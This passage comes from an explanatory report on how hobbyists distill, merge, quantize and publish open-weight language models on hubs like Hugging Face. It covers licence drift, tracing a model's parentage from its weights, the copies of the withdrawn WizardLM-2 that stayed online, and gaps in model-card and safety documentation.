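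WollyMonjac published the weights, source code and training script, but not the exact prompts given to Claude, so an outsider can retrain the model but not repeat the whole process. Centrum.cz notes that Anthropic restricts training competing general-purpose chatbots on Claude's outputs, and that it is unclear whether the restriction covers a narrow quiz model.

In another hobby project, described in Tom's Hardware's *35-year-old SNES runs ChatGPT, accelerated with a Super FX 2 chip*, the blogger Benj Edwards distilled OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b into a chatbot for the Super Nintendo, a games console from the early 1990s. The chatbot has 2.2 million parameters, less than one 50,000th as many as the original model. One version includes the opening sentences of 150,000 Wikipedia articles to make up for some of the lost knowledge. The reviewer still found the chatbot of little practical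 use.

Both models are curiosities, and a developer who trains a student with several billion parameters can expect it to be much more capable. But a student of any size learns only what its examples contain. If none of them show the teacher declining a request, the student has no refusal to imitate when it receives a harmful request.

### Merging

A merge combines the weights of existing models by arithmetic. It involves no training, so the maker needs no training examples. A 12-billion-parameter model such as Naphula's takes up 24 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Tools like mergekit can process files of that size piece by piece, without a graphics card.

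The simplest method is a weighted average. For models X and Y, the maker picks a number α between 0 and 1 and calculates every weight as:

α × X + (1 − α) × Y

Another method, task arithmetic, starts from the base model that X and Y share. The maker subtracts the base's weights from those of each model to find what fine-tuning changed, then adds both sets of changes to the base. The table shows the two methods for just two weights. In this example, one developer has fine-tuned the base for Polish, which changed the first weight, and another for programming, which changed the second.

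| Model | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuned for Polish | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuned for programming | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Equal average of the two | 0.6 | −0.05 |
| Base plus both changes | 0.7 | −0.2 |

Averaging keeps half of each change, while addition keeps both in full. Addition looks better in this example only because the two developers changed different weights. If the programming model had also moved the first weight, from 0.5 down to 0.3, the changes of +0.2 and −0.2 would have cancelled out, leaving that weight at 0.5 in the merged model. Many changes overlap across billions of weights, so some merging methods drop the smallest changes or resolve conflicts between positive and negative changes before adding the rest.

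Merging normally works only between models with the same design and a common ancestor, which keeps their weights aligned. Two models pretrained separately may perform the same task with weights in different positions, so averaging them produces noise.

Everything in a merge comes from its parents, but nobody can predict from the parents alone how the result will behave. Makers commonly try several values of α, run a few tests and publish the version that does best. This favours whatever those tests measure, and changes in other behaviour can go unnoticed. Merging also complicates a model's ancestry, because a merged model has more than one parent and a family that includes merges no longer forms a simple tree. Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their comparison of related models for this reason.

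### Quantization

Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, is usually the cheapest way to make a model. The converted model keeps the original's design and tokenizer, and every weight stays close to its old value. At 4 bits per weight instead of 16, an 8-billion-parameter model shrinks from 16 gigabytes to 4 and fits on an ordinary laptop.

Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the program has to round the weights. It typically divides them into small groups and gives each group its own step size. With a step of 0.1, the available values run from −0.8 to 0.7, so a weight of 0.437 becomes 0.4 and one of 0.03 becomes 0. The program also has to store the step sizes, and one 16-bit step for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, which makes the file 4.5 gigabytes instead of 4.

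A single large weight can make rounding less accurate for the rest of its group. If one weight is 3.5, the step has to grow to 0.5 to include it, and every weight in the group between −0.25 and 0.25 becomes 0. Better methods treat such outliers separately, or run sample text through the model and choose the rounding that changes its output least. The choice of sample text matters, since English text may preserve the model's English better than its Thai.

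Many of the small rounding errors cancel out, so a 4-bit copy usually performs close to the original on general tests. The loss tends to grow quickly below 4 bits, since 3 bits allow eight values and 2 bits only four. Some answers change even at 4 bits. When two possible next tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can reverse their order, and one different token can change the rest of the answer. An average benchmark score can hide these changes because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. Nobody can recover the original weights from the converted file, because different values, such as 0.437 and 0.36, both become 0.4.

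Developers often combine these techniques and build on one another's derivatives. Laufer and colleagues describe a Granite 3.1 language model from IBM whose family on the hub had 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, 13 by quantization and five by fine-tuning. None of those quantizations and only two of the fine-tunes had descendants of their own. Most of the 146 derivatives were at least two steps removed from anything IBM had released.

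### Why people do it and how they organise

The best evidence on developers' motives comes from interviews by Linåker and colleagues covering 14 open-model projects, but it is only indirect evidence about hobbyists. The researchers looked for projects beyond hobby level and began with a list of 250 heavily downloaded models. The list contained no community projects, so they added some from their own knowledge. The final sample includes Meta and the Chinese technology company Ant Group, and none of the 14 projects belongs to a single individual.

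Language was a strong motive for the smaller projects. Developers of Polish, Thai and African models felt that the large laboratories had served their languages badly. The interviewee from Masakhane said African researchers had to pay for access to text collections in African languages. The makers of Typhoon, a Thai model, modified existing models because this was cheaper than the alternatives and easier to adapt to their needs.

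Other motives concern personal advancement. People wanted recognition from their peers, and academics wanted citations. Volunteers joined BigScience partly to learn. Masakhane teaches students to program, train models and write papers, and several have gone on to graduate study abroad. Meta's aim of getting its models onto other companies' devices clearly does not apply to hobbyists, but these personal motives probably do, since publishing a model is a cheap way to practise and show their skills.

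The volunteer projects were open to anyone, but few people did the training. SpeakLeash has about 100 active members and 3,500 passive ones on its chat server, and its founders make the critical decisions about training. The project's representative said that few other people in Poland had the skills and that it would be inefficient to involve 300 people in a training run. The wider community collects text, builds tools and helps with testing.

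EleutherAI divides authority similarly. Its core team decides what goes into the two software libraries, because a careless change could break other people's systems. Anyone can start a separate project on the group's chat server. BigScience relied more on committees, which an EleutherAI interviewee considered slow and prone to compromise, though Hugging Face's chief scientific officer had the final say.

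Outsiders who supply processors have some influence over what these groups can do. Masakhane uses credits from Google and OpenAI and a share of Canada's national research computers. The National Library of Norway trained many of its early models on chips that Google supplied on the condition that the library publish the research. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model at home needs no such arrangement, so no outside institution has a reason to ask about the project.

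Volunteer work is also hard to sustain. Masakhane decided to hire a community manager because volunteers left when their jobs or lives changed. The Ant Group interviewee said that many open-source AI projects last a month or two and then vanish. Their files can stay online after that, with nobody to answer questions or fix faults.

Safety hardly came up in the interviews. Linåker and colleagues call its absence striking and recommend further research on it. Their interview guide dealt with collaboration, motives and governance, so the absence is weaker evidence of neglect than it may seem. SpeakLeash, for example, did give safety some attention. It ran a public survey to identify toxic text and received more than 60,000 responses.

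## How a model is published and copied

Publishing a finished model on Hugging Face requires an account and takes a few minutes, plus upload time. Hugging Face's *Getting Started with Repositories* describes the steps. The maker opens a form, chooses an owner (their own account or an organisation they belong to), names the repository and makes it public or private. They can also choose a licence or leave that field blank. They then add the files through the website, a command-line tool or Git, a program that records changes to files.

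### What goes into the repository

A language model's repository normally contains:

- Weight files. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends a format called safetensors over the older pickle format. A pickle file can run hidden code when someone opens it.
- A configuration file, which gives the model's design, such as the number of layers and the size of each.
- Tokenizer files, which must match the weights.
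- A chat template, which tells software how to arrange a conversation as one long text, with markers for where each person's turn begins. Instruction tuning uses one particular arrangement, and a model often answers worse with another.
- A model card, with a block of metadata at the top for the licence, languages, training data and base model.

The base-model field takes the name of another repository, or several names for a merge. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the hub infers which of its four types of link between models applies, but the maker can also set the type by hand. Makers can leave out almost all of this information.

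| Item | Compulsory? | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, name, public or private | Yes | The maker can't create the repository |
| Licence | No | Users can't tell what the maker permits |
| Model card | No | The model's page has no description |
| Metadata | No | The page shows a warning but stays online |
| Base model | No | The hub may not link the model to its parent |
| Configuration, tokenizer, chat template | No | Many programs can't load the model or format a conversation |
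| Access requests | No | Anyone can download the files from a public repository |

Hugging Face's *Building a model card*, part of its course on language models, says that cards "are not a requirement when publishing models". A Hugging Face page called *Example Model* has only a title and a warning about missing metadata. When makers upload a card through the company's Python library, Hugging Face validates it first and returns an error if it fails. This check can catch an entry in the wrong format, but it can't verify that the maker has named the right base model.

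A repository doesn't always contain a working model. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) listed 2.67 million public model repositories on 28 February 2026. Of the 1.94 million that were about six months old or more, only half held at least 300 megabytes. The researchers excluded the smaller ones because small repositories often have no model files, though a limit that high also excludes many adapters.

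Many makers leave the licence blank. Toscano, in *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, examined about 20,000 models on Hugging Face and found that roughly half had no licence. Nearly 60% of the models labelled "open" gave users no stated permission to do anything with them. The sample is not random, because he searched for models tagged "open" or "open source". He called the sample a tenth of the hub, but it was closer to a hundredth, since the hub held around two million models at the time. Toscano suggests that hubs require a licence at upload.

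A maker can also gate a model, so that users have to request access before they download it. The gate is off by default, according to Hugging Face's *Gated models*. Unless the maker chooses to review requests, the hub approves them automatically, and anyone who shares their personal information gets the files. The maker can withdraw a user's access later, but this does not affect files the user has already saved.

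The gate also applies only to the repository where the maker set it up. In the forum thread *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, one user was waiting for permission to download Meta's Llama models, and another suggested looking for an ungated copy, such as one uploaded by Unsloth.

### How copies spread and what they lose

Someone usually converts a model's files to GGUF for use on home computers. Hugging Face's *GGUF* describes it as a single-file format that contains a model's weights and metadata. The metadata normally includes the configuration, tokenizer and chat template, so a program can run the model from that file alone. Whoever converts the model often quantizes it at the same time.

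The main program for running GGUF files is llama.cpp. Its developers now work at Hugging Face, and the code remains under the permissive MIT licence, according to SitePoint's *GGML Joins Hugging Face*. They released version 1.0.0 on 13 November 2026, and EconoTimes' *Hugging Face team releases llama.cpp with firmer version rules* reports that it supports more than 150 variants of model design. LM Studio and Ollama, two popular applications for running models at home, are built on llama.cpp.

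People who use llama.cpp or Ollama can download a model without visiting its page, so they may never see the licence, the model card or a warning the maker recently added. According to Hugging Face's *GGUF usage with llama.cpp*, llama.cpp needs only the names of the repository and the file. Ollama can fetch a GGUF model from the Hugging Face hub with one command, and Hugging Face notes that users can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation.

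Makers have even less control over copies on other hubs. According to Mintlify's *Obtaining models*, changing one setting makes llama.cpp download from ModelScope instead of Hugging Face. The command is otherwise the same, but the two sites have separate accounts, so a familiar username on ModelScope may belong to someone else. Corrections on Hugging Face reach the ModelScope copy only if someone uploads them there too.

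People who use a model through a paid interface send text to a company's computers and get an answer back. They don't receive the model file, so they have to trust the company about which weights produced the answer.

| Step | What users normally still get | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion to GGUF | Rounded weights, tokenizer, chat template | Exact weights, model card, link to the original |
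| Running the file at home | The model and its template | Any view of the card and licence, the maker's system prompt |
| Copying to another hub | The files | Later corrections, questions from users, the original download count |
| Paid interface | The model's answers | The file, its precision, and proof of which model is running |

The surviving copies of WizardLM-2 show most of these losses. A team at Microsoft released this family of models in April 2024, and Microsoft withdrew it within hours. The largest has 141 billion parameters. The team asked users to begin every conversation with an exact passage describing a chat with a helpful and polite assistant.

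A user called alpindale republished *WizardLM-2-8x22B* with most of its original card, including the passage, the name of the base model and the licence. The republished card does not mention that Microsoft withdrew the model. A GGUF conversion on the hub, *Llamacpp Quantizations of WizardLM-2-8x22B*, has an empty slot where the passage should go, and its link to the original model leads to Microsoft's withdrawn page. Its 4-bit version alone takes up about 86 gigabytes.

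Other copies come with even less documentation. Canuma's model card for *WizardLM-2-8x22B-4bit* names his own re-upload as the source and refers readers to the card there, which helps only while that page exists. The model card praxeswolf0d published for *WizardLM-2-8x22B-GGUF* is 134 bytes long, about the length of a short sentence.

MLX Community's *WizardLM2-8x22B-4bit-mlx* has no card, so visitors have nothing to correct the hub's automatic label, which gives the model's size as 22.1 billion parameters instead of 141 billion. The hub apparently counts stored numbers rather than weights. This format packs eight 4-bit weights into each stored number, so 141 billion weights take up about 17.6 billion numbers. The values needed to undo the rounding probably account for the other 4.5 billion.

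Conversion doesn't have to lose this much. The copy at Ollama includes the template, the required passage and the full text of the licence.

Featherless, a paid service, offers alpindale's copy of WizardLM-2 8x22B at 8 bits per weight and states this on its page, *alpindale/WizardLM-2-8x22B* (2024). *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, from OctoAI, another paid service, reports that the company served the model under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" because it planned to keep changing which variant it offered. A customer using that name on different days could therefore have received answers from different models.

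### Family trees and changing licences

A model's family tree links a base model to everything people have made from it, directly or through other derivatives. Laufer and colleagues used the hub's records to draw these trees for 1.86 million models. Many trees are wide and shallow because most people start from the original model, but some chains run to nearly 40 generations.

One study compared models' metadata the way biologists compare genes. Models from the same family have more in common than models picked at random, and two fine-tunes of the same parent tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. If each maker changed the metadata at random, the fine-tunes would resemble the parent more than each other, so makers must be changing the same things in similar ways. Derivatives tend to list fewer languages, usually English, and to have model cards about half as long.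 The study compared only the information on models' pages, so it can't show whether the models behave alike.

Licences change in a consistent direction too. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 links between a parent model and its derivative, and found that the two had different licences in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000. They checked which way the change usually went between each pair of common licences, then looked for the ordering of 20 licences that best fitted these directions. 84% of the changes followed that ordering. The licences for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3.1 come first, so derivatives tend to move away from them, while Apache 2.0 and several other open licences come later.

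The study describes this as a drift from restrictive licences to permissive ones or to copyleft ones such as the GPL. That is broadly right, but one of the last eight licences in the ordering bans commercial use, and another restricts what people may do with the model.

The base model's licence determines whether people can release a modified version under different terms. MIT and Apache 2.0 allow this if they keep the original notices, and Apache also requires them to include a copy of the licence. Someone who fine-tunes an Apache model can therefore publish the result under a stricter licence.

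Moving a derivative from a strict licence to a permissive one is much harder to justify. The Gemma licence quoted by Laufer and colleagues requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include a copy of Google's agreement, which rules out uses such as sexual chatbots. Publishing a fine-tuned Gemma model under MIT alone would break that condition. Yet derivatives of Gemma models that change licence most often switch to Apache or MIT. The same problem arises when the base model's licence bans commercial use, because the derivative's author can't grant a permission they never had.

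WizardLM followed its base models' licence terms for WizardLM-2. It announced two of the models under Apache 2.0 and a third under Meta's Llama 2 licence, presumably because it had built the third on Llama 2.

A changed licence tag doesn't prove that a maker broke the terms. The maker might choose Apache for their own changes and include Google's agreement as a separate file, which a comparison of tags would not show. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Carelessness probably also explains some of the changes, since many upload tools fill in the metadata automatically. *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face* (Stalnaker, 2025), a study of 760,460 models, also concludes that models and datasets need better licence management.

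It is unclear how far a laboratory could enforce its original terms. If copyright doesn't cover weights, the laboratory would have to rely on the licence as a contract, and someone who downloaded a mislabelled derivative may never have agreed to it. Trusting the label is still risky, because a firm that builds a product on a derivative labelled MIT could later find that the base model's terms forbid the product.

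### Checking a model's origin from its weights

Family trees are only as accurate as the information makers enter. A maker can leave the base model blank by mistake, name the wrong version, or hide a parent whose licence is inconvenient. The hub's four types of relationship don't include a plain copy, so a re-upload of WizardLM-2 with its original metadata can look like a separate fine-tune of Mixtral 8x22B, the Mistral model that Microsoft's team started from.

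A fine-tuned model's weights provide independent evidence of its parentage, because they stay fairly close to the parent's. Researchers have good ways to tell whether two models are related. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried an existing test that compares only models' outputs. It found 91% of 160 related pairs, and more than 99% of the pairs it reported were correct. But most such tests give the same result whichever model comes first, so they can't show which one is the parent.

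Li and colleagues solve this by adding a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. To compare models A and B with witness W, they treat each model's weights as a point in space and calculate:

overlap at A = cosine of the angle between (B − A) and (W − A)

They then calculate the overlap at B in the same way, and the model with the lower overlap is probably the parent.

Suppose two hobbyists fine-tune the same base model, and their changes to the weights are equal in size but unrelated in direction. The directions from the base model to the two derivatives are at a right angle, so their overlap is 0. The directions from either derivative to the other two models are only 45 degrees apart, which gives an overlap of 0.71. The test correctly identifies the base model as the parent because it has the lowest overlap.

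The test can fail if the two derivatives changed in similar directions. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between their changes, and let λ be the size of the child's change divided by the size of the witness's. The method identifies the parent correctly only if:

ρ < λ / 2

If the child changed a tenth as much as the witness, ρ has to be below 0.05. Li and colleagues found that ρ is typically small. It could be larger when different developers train their models on the same public set of examples.

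Li and colleagues tested the method on 176 language models from 16 families, each with one base model. It picked the correct parent in 95.3% of comparisons. A variant that uses only the main directions of change found the base model in all 16 families. The method was less accurate (82.4%) at distinguishing a parent and child from two models with the same parent. The whole evaluation took about eight hours on one graphics processor, so a hub or an outside researcher could run it on selected families.

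The researchers took the correct answers from model cards and the hub's metadata, which is hard to avoid, so they measured how well the method agrees with declared parentage. A few false declarations would not change the overall results much, but a model whose maker has hidden its parent may differ in other ways from the models tested. The method also works only when the family is known in advance and a third related model with the same design is available.

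In a licence dispute, this kind of evidence could show that one model probably came from another. It can't show who made the change, what examples they used, whether they had permission or how the altered model behaves.

### Why a release is hard to recall

A maker who finds a fault in a model can delete the repository, make it private or add a warning to the card. They can also name a newer version in the metadata, and the hub then links to it from the old page. None of this affects copies that people have already saved, and the maker usually doesn't know who has them.

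The best-known example came from Microsoft rather than an independent developer. Its WizardLM team announced WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024. Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to a report summarised in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). The board tested whether a model could carry out harmful tasks, such as producing violent content. The team published without completing this process, and Microsoft deleted the model from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours.

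The WizardLM team apologised on Hugging Face. It said it had not released a model for months, was unfamiliar with the new process and had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing. It promised to finish the test quickly and release the model again.

By then, several people had downloaded the files and uploaded them elsewhere. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* predicted that nobody could ever remove the model from the internet, and so far that has been correct. In July 2026, alpindale's copy was still online, with 9,808 downloads in the previous month. Ollama's page shows about 615,000 downloads for its versions, though that total probably dates from early 2025. Some of these downloads may be automatic. OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* page still listed the model under Microsoft's name in October 2026.

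Finding all the copies would be difficult. One is titled *wiz lm 2* on Hugging Face, which does not track its downloads. Users also no longer have an official page where they can get a checksum to confirm that a copy matches the original.

The licence would make a legal recall difficult too. Apache 2.0 grants permission that the owner can't revoke, so people who follow its terms may keep using and sharing the model. Microsoft might argue that the researchers had no authority to release it, but the copies have stayed publicly available online for more than two years.

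The missed test does not show that WizardLM-2 was unusually dangerous. OctoAI ran its own toxicity test after the withdrawal and published the results, which it could do only because it still had the weights. People who kept copies could study the model for faults, but could also keep using it without any test.

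## What small developers document

The main document that comes with a model on a hub is its model card. Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed the format in 2019 in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wanted developers to publish a short account of what a model is for, how they tested it and who it works badly for. Hugging Face adopted the format after members of the team moved there, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

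### From the 2019 proposal to the present template

| Section in the 2019 proposal | What the developer writes there | Place in Hugging Face's template |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Maker, date, version, type, licence, contact | Model Details |
| Intended use | Expected users and uses, and uses to avoid | Uses |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment or conditions that may affect performance | A subheading under Evaluation |
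| Metrics | How the developer measured performance, and why that way | A subheading under Evaluation |
| Evaluation data | The test data and the reason for choosing it | A subheading under Evaluation |
| Training data | What the model learned from | Training Details |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor, alone and in combination | Results, under Evaluation |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks and possible harms | Bias, Risks, and Limitations |
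| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and advice to users | Recommendations, under the same heading |

The factors and the quantitative analyses were the most original part of the proposal. One of its two example cards, for software that detects smiling faces, gives error rates for men and women, for younger and older people, and for combinations such as older men, because a good average can hide frequent errors for one group.

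Hugging Face's template adds sections for sample code, carbon emissions and technical specifications to the 2019 model card format, but has no heading for safety tests. The 2019 format suits a team that trained a model for one task and chose the data itself. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a Qwen model can describe their own examples but knows little about the data Alibaba used to train it, and people may use the fine-tuned model for almost anything.

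Software can create a card from the template during upload, with "More Information Needed" wherever the maker has not yet written anything. Some makers never replace this text. The card for BrandtB's *riddler 1.0* still has the template's title, "Model Card for Model ID". Featherless offers customers *kilma-v1-base* (2026), a model with 7.6 billion parameters whose card does not state its type, languages or training.

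A model card can also be empty. ritzzai's *OPRM-32B* has no description, but its page still shows an MIT licence, the Qwen2 architecture and a count of 33 billion parameters, because the hub takes these from the metadata and the files. The page lists no parent model, though someone has already published a quantized version.

### What researchers found in the cards

In July 2022, only 21,902 of the hub's 55,280 models (40%) had a card with anything in it, Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues report in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023). They examined 378 of these cards and found that makers wrote about ethical considerations least often. By 2025, 67% of the 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues studied had a card. Half of those cards had fewer than about 240 words, and the shortest had 11 characters. Some of the increase probably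 came from software that writes cards automatically.

The best-known figures on what model cards contain come from *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?* (Pepe, Nardone and colleagues, 2024), which used February 2023 data on 159,132 models. Metadata tags named a training dataset for 22,572 models (14%) and a licence for 50,506 (32%). Because developers can also describe their data in prose, the researchers read 389 cards, with two people judging each one. They found some description of the training data in 226 cards (58%) and of possible bias in 72 (18%).

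The results from those 389 cards do not apply to the whole hub. Pepe and colleagues chose the most downloaded models for each kind of task, because they wanted to study models that people use. The median model in their sample had 148,329 downloads, compared with zero for the median model on the hub. They also left out the 36,109 models whose makers had not stated a task. The share of all models with a description of bias was therefore probably well below 18%. Within the sample, 55 of the 249 cards for language models (22%) described possible bias, compared with 17 of the 140 cards for other kinds of model (12%).

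The hub-wide percentages are uncertain too. The paper's breakdown by task adds up to 132,132 models, 27,000 fewer than the stated total, yet it includes all 50,506 licences. If the smaller total is right, 17% of models named a training dataset and 38% had a licence. With either total, most models named no training dataset and most had no licence. The team has since published a longitudinal study, *Datasets, bias, licenses, and terms of use* (Pepe, Nardone and colleagues, 2026).

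More recently, Chae and colleagues analysed the cards of the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on 11 January 2026.

| What the maker provides | All models | Most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| A model card | 67% (Laufer, 2025) | 99.6% (Chae, 2026) |
| A licence | 32% (Pepe, 2023 data) | 85% (Chae, 2026) |
| Training data | 14%, counting tags only (Pepe, 2023 data) | 58%, anywhere in the card (Pepe, 2023 data) |
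| A description of possible bias | No figure | 18% (Pepe, 2023 data) |
| Safety-related wording | No figure | 75% (Chae, 2026) |

Each model counts once in all these percentages, however many people download it. The left-hand column is closer to what a typical developer writes, and the right-hand column is closer to what comes with a typical download, because a small number of models receive nearly all downloads. The columns differ in date and method, so the gaps between them are only approximate.

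The 75% figure almost certainly overstates how many popular models have useful safety information. It appears to come from a keyword search, with the keywords grouped by type of risk. The keywords for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons include every word that begins with "capabilit", so a card that mentions a model's coding capabilities would count as discussing weapons. This may explain why 256 cards fell under weapons and only 183 under harmful bias. Chae and colleagues themselves complain that many safety sections contain only general warnings, with no account of what the developer tested or how the model failed.

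### Whether documentation gets worse with each alteration

Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives' cards are about half as long as their parents', with an average difference of around 5,000 characters. That implies roughly 10,000 characters for parents and 5,000 for derivatives. Even the derivatives' cards would then be longer than the average across the hub, which is 3,576 characters.

Much of the difference between the parent and child models' cards may simply be the difference between a laboratory's card and a small developer's. Laboratories made many of the base models that have thousands of derivatives, and they had staff to document them. The researchers seem to have averaged over pairs of parent and child, which would count each of those base models thousands of times. The comparison therefore does not show that every alteration removes half of what was in the parent's card.

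The method could also undercount the loss of documentation. Developers normally name the base model in the model card's metadata, so an altered model without a card is likely to be missing from the family tree. This may be why Laufer and colleagues found cards for almost every model in a tree.

About 30% of model cards for derivatives contain the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". The wording appears in cards for fine-tunes and adapters but not for merges or quantizations, so it probably comes from training software. An automatic card can still be useful if the software records the base model and training settings correctly, but it can't include the developer's reasons for making the model or what they noticed when they tried it.

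### Popular models and independent developers

Developers of popular models tend to write more documentation. Wu and colleagues studied 66,909 models from February 2026, after excluding new models, small repositories and models with fewer than two likes. The likes requirement removed 93% of the models left after the other exclusions. They compared the top 10% with the bottom 80%, once by monthly downloads and once by likes. By both measures, popular models had longer cards, more code examples and more links to GitHub and research papers.

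The researchers also trained classifiers to predict popularity from 31 features, such as the length of the card and the size of the model. When they measured popularity by downloads, the best classifier ranked a popular model above an unpopular one 86% of the time. A well-known organisation can put more work into documentation and would get more downloads anyway, so this result doesn't show that longer cards attract users. None of the 31 features records whether the maker discusses risks or tested the model for safety, so the study can't show whether popular models are better documented in that respect.

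Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between downloads and the number of safety keywords within their 500 models. The two results are compatible because this comparison covers only very popular models and leaves out the neglected ones that make up most of the hub. Long cards with many code examples may also contain little about safety.

None of these studies compares how much independent developers and companies document. The hub-wide figures are the best indication of what independent developers do, since most models seem to come from outside the large laboratories, but they also include coursework and abandoned uploads. Wu and colleagues grouped models by their makers' affiliation and found that a classifier trained on one group usually predicted popularity less well in another. The features associated with popularity may therefore differ between companies' models and hobbyists'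 models.

Not all large companies document their models well either. In the analysis by Chae and colleagues, Meta's and Google's model cards had many safety keywords, while Qwen's had relatively few. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the cards do not mention it, so small developers may not know it exists. Qwen is the most common starting point for derivatives, so many of these developers start from a card with little safety information to pass on.

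### What a user can learn about My Name is Riemann

Riemann Computing has written more about its model, My Name is Riemann, than many small developers do about theirs. It published a technical account on Hugging Face on 28 October 2026 and summarised it in a press release a week later. The release is promotional but also lists weaknesses.

| What a user might ask | What Riemann Computing announced |
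|---|---|
| Where did the weights come from? | The firm enlarged OpenPeerLLM, its own model of 163 million parameters, in stages |
| How much text did training use? | About 2.16 billion tokens in the last stage, with no figure for earlier stages |
| What was in that text? | Nothing |
| Did the firm train the model to follow instructions or decline harmful requests? | Nothing |
| How well does it perform? | Two measures on 1,000 held-out pairs of prompts and completions |
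| How does it respond to harmful requests? | Nothing |
| What is it for? | Experiments and further development; it is not a finished consumer chatbot |
| What needs more work? | Broader evaluation, more training data and a better training process |
| What licence applies? | Nothing |

The two measures are less informative about the model than they seem. Token accuracy rose by 0.11 percentage points. Negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities, fell from 1.323 to 1.310. This is equivalent to raising the typical probability of the correct token from 26.6% to 27.0%.

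In both cases, the firm tested the model with and without a controller it had added. The firm's Hugging Face account, OpenPeer AI, describes software that fits such controllers to a model without changing its weights. The scores therefore show what the controller contributed. They do not compare the 13.1-billion-parameter model with its much smaller ancestor or with anyone else's model, so a user can't tell whether making it 80 times larger improved it.

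The documentation for the model's ancestor, OpenPeerLLM, does not supply the missing information. The "evaluation results" on Nassief's card are the number of passes through the training data and the size of the model, neither of which measures quality. Another version of the card gives scores of 78.5 for accuracy, 82.1 for coherence and 91.2 for "network efficiency". The accuracy score is higher than the larger model's 67.73%, but this does not show that the smaller model is better, because nothing indicates that the firm used the same test for both.

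That version lists one training dataset, a public collection of prompts for ChatGPT. OpenPeer AI's page listed eight models and no public datasets, and My Name is Riemann was not yet among the models. The card for OpenPeerLLM lists several licences, including a Creative Commons licence for "documentation and models". This settles the terms for that small model, but users of My Name is Riemann need to check the terms for the version they download.

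The documentation for another enlarged model, *Karnak-6B-v1.0*, has almost the opposite gaps. Its developer made this Arabic and English model by adding layers to a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and training it further. The card names the exact Qwen version, so users can look up what Alibaba published about it. However, it describes the new training data only as "high-quality, filtered", which almost any developer would say about their own dataset.

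Reflection 70B, released in September 2024, had a more familiar problem: other people could not reproduce its scores. Impressive results give outsiders a reason to run a model and check them. Riemann Computing claims so little for its model that few people are likely to check its figures, which may be accurate. Readers still need information about how the model responds when someone asks it for help with a crime.

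### A new safety card after each alteration

Chae and colleagues want developers to publish a separate safety card for every open-weight model, along with an acceptable use policy and a licence written for models rather than software. Their template puts a model's origins before its benchmark scores because, they argue, people can't understand its safety without knowing which other models influenced it.

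| Part of the safety card | What the developer fills in | What it would take for a hobbyist |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and use | Type, size, access to tools, intended and discouraged uses | A few minutes |
| Heritage | Base model, merging method, and any model that supplied training examples or judged answers | A few minutes with good notes |
| Alignment | Safety tuning, sources of feedback, and attempts by testers to make the model misbehave | Easy for their own work, often impossible for the base model's |
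| Observed behaviour | Responses to harmful requests made directly, in other words, as role-play or over several turns | A series of tests, with someone or something to judge the answers |
| Gaps | Known failures and everything the developer did not test | A few minutes |

The heritage section covers relationships that the hub has no field for. WollyMonjac, for example, would list Claude Opus 5.5 as an influence on Tiny-2.1, even though the model contains none of Claude's weights. Developers can also use the section to admit that they can't fully describe what a model learned from another company's system.

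Under the template, anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes a model "must update or replace" its safety card with new evaluations. They may refer to the base model's card but not copy it word for word. Chae and colleagues suggest at least spot-checking the most important safety scenarios, even after a seemingly minor change. This would stop a hobbyist from presenting a laboratory's results as if they described the altered model.

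The rule is too strict if applied literally. Someone who uploads an exact copy of a model would gain nothing by repeating the tests and could link to the original card instead. Quantization changes the weights, but some accounts convert hundreds of models, and fully testing each one would take far more work than converting it. The template is also inconsistent about when it requires new tests. Its closing guidelines require them only after "significant modifications", a term they do not define.

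The rule is part of a voluntary proposal, which would rely on platforms and users to encourage compliance, for instance through badges or better placement in search results. Under the proposal, hubs could also automatically pass information about a model's origins to its derivatives. That would help with the base model's name and version, which small developers often omit, but hubs could not supply results for tests that nobody has run.

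A common objection to such schemes is that more fields produce more boilerplate. Chae and colleagues cite legal research on nutrition labels and privacy notices, which found that required disclosures often fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. They reply that model cards are for technically capable developers rather than ordinary consumers. This answer is reasonable for a company choosing a model for its product, but less convincing for someone who downloads a quantized file with one command and never opens the model's page.

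The template is also not designed around the people who have to write the cards. It has well over a hundred boxes and blanks, and many small developers have not completed the shorter template that Hugging Face already provides. A hobbyist who faces a long form might tick the reassuring boxes without running any tests. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers may report selectively, and recommend outside audits and checks by platforms, but these would cost money that volunteer projects rarely have.

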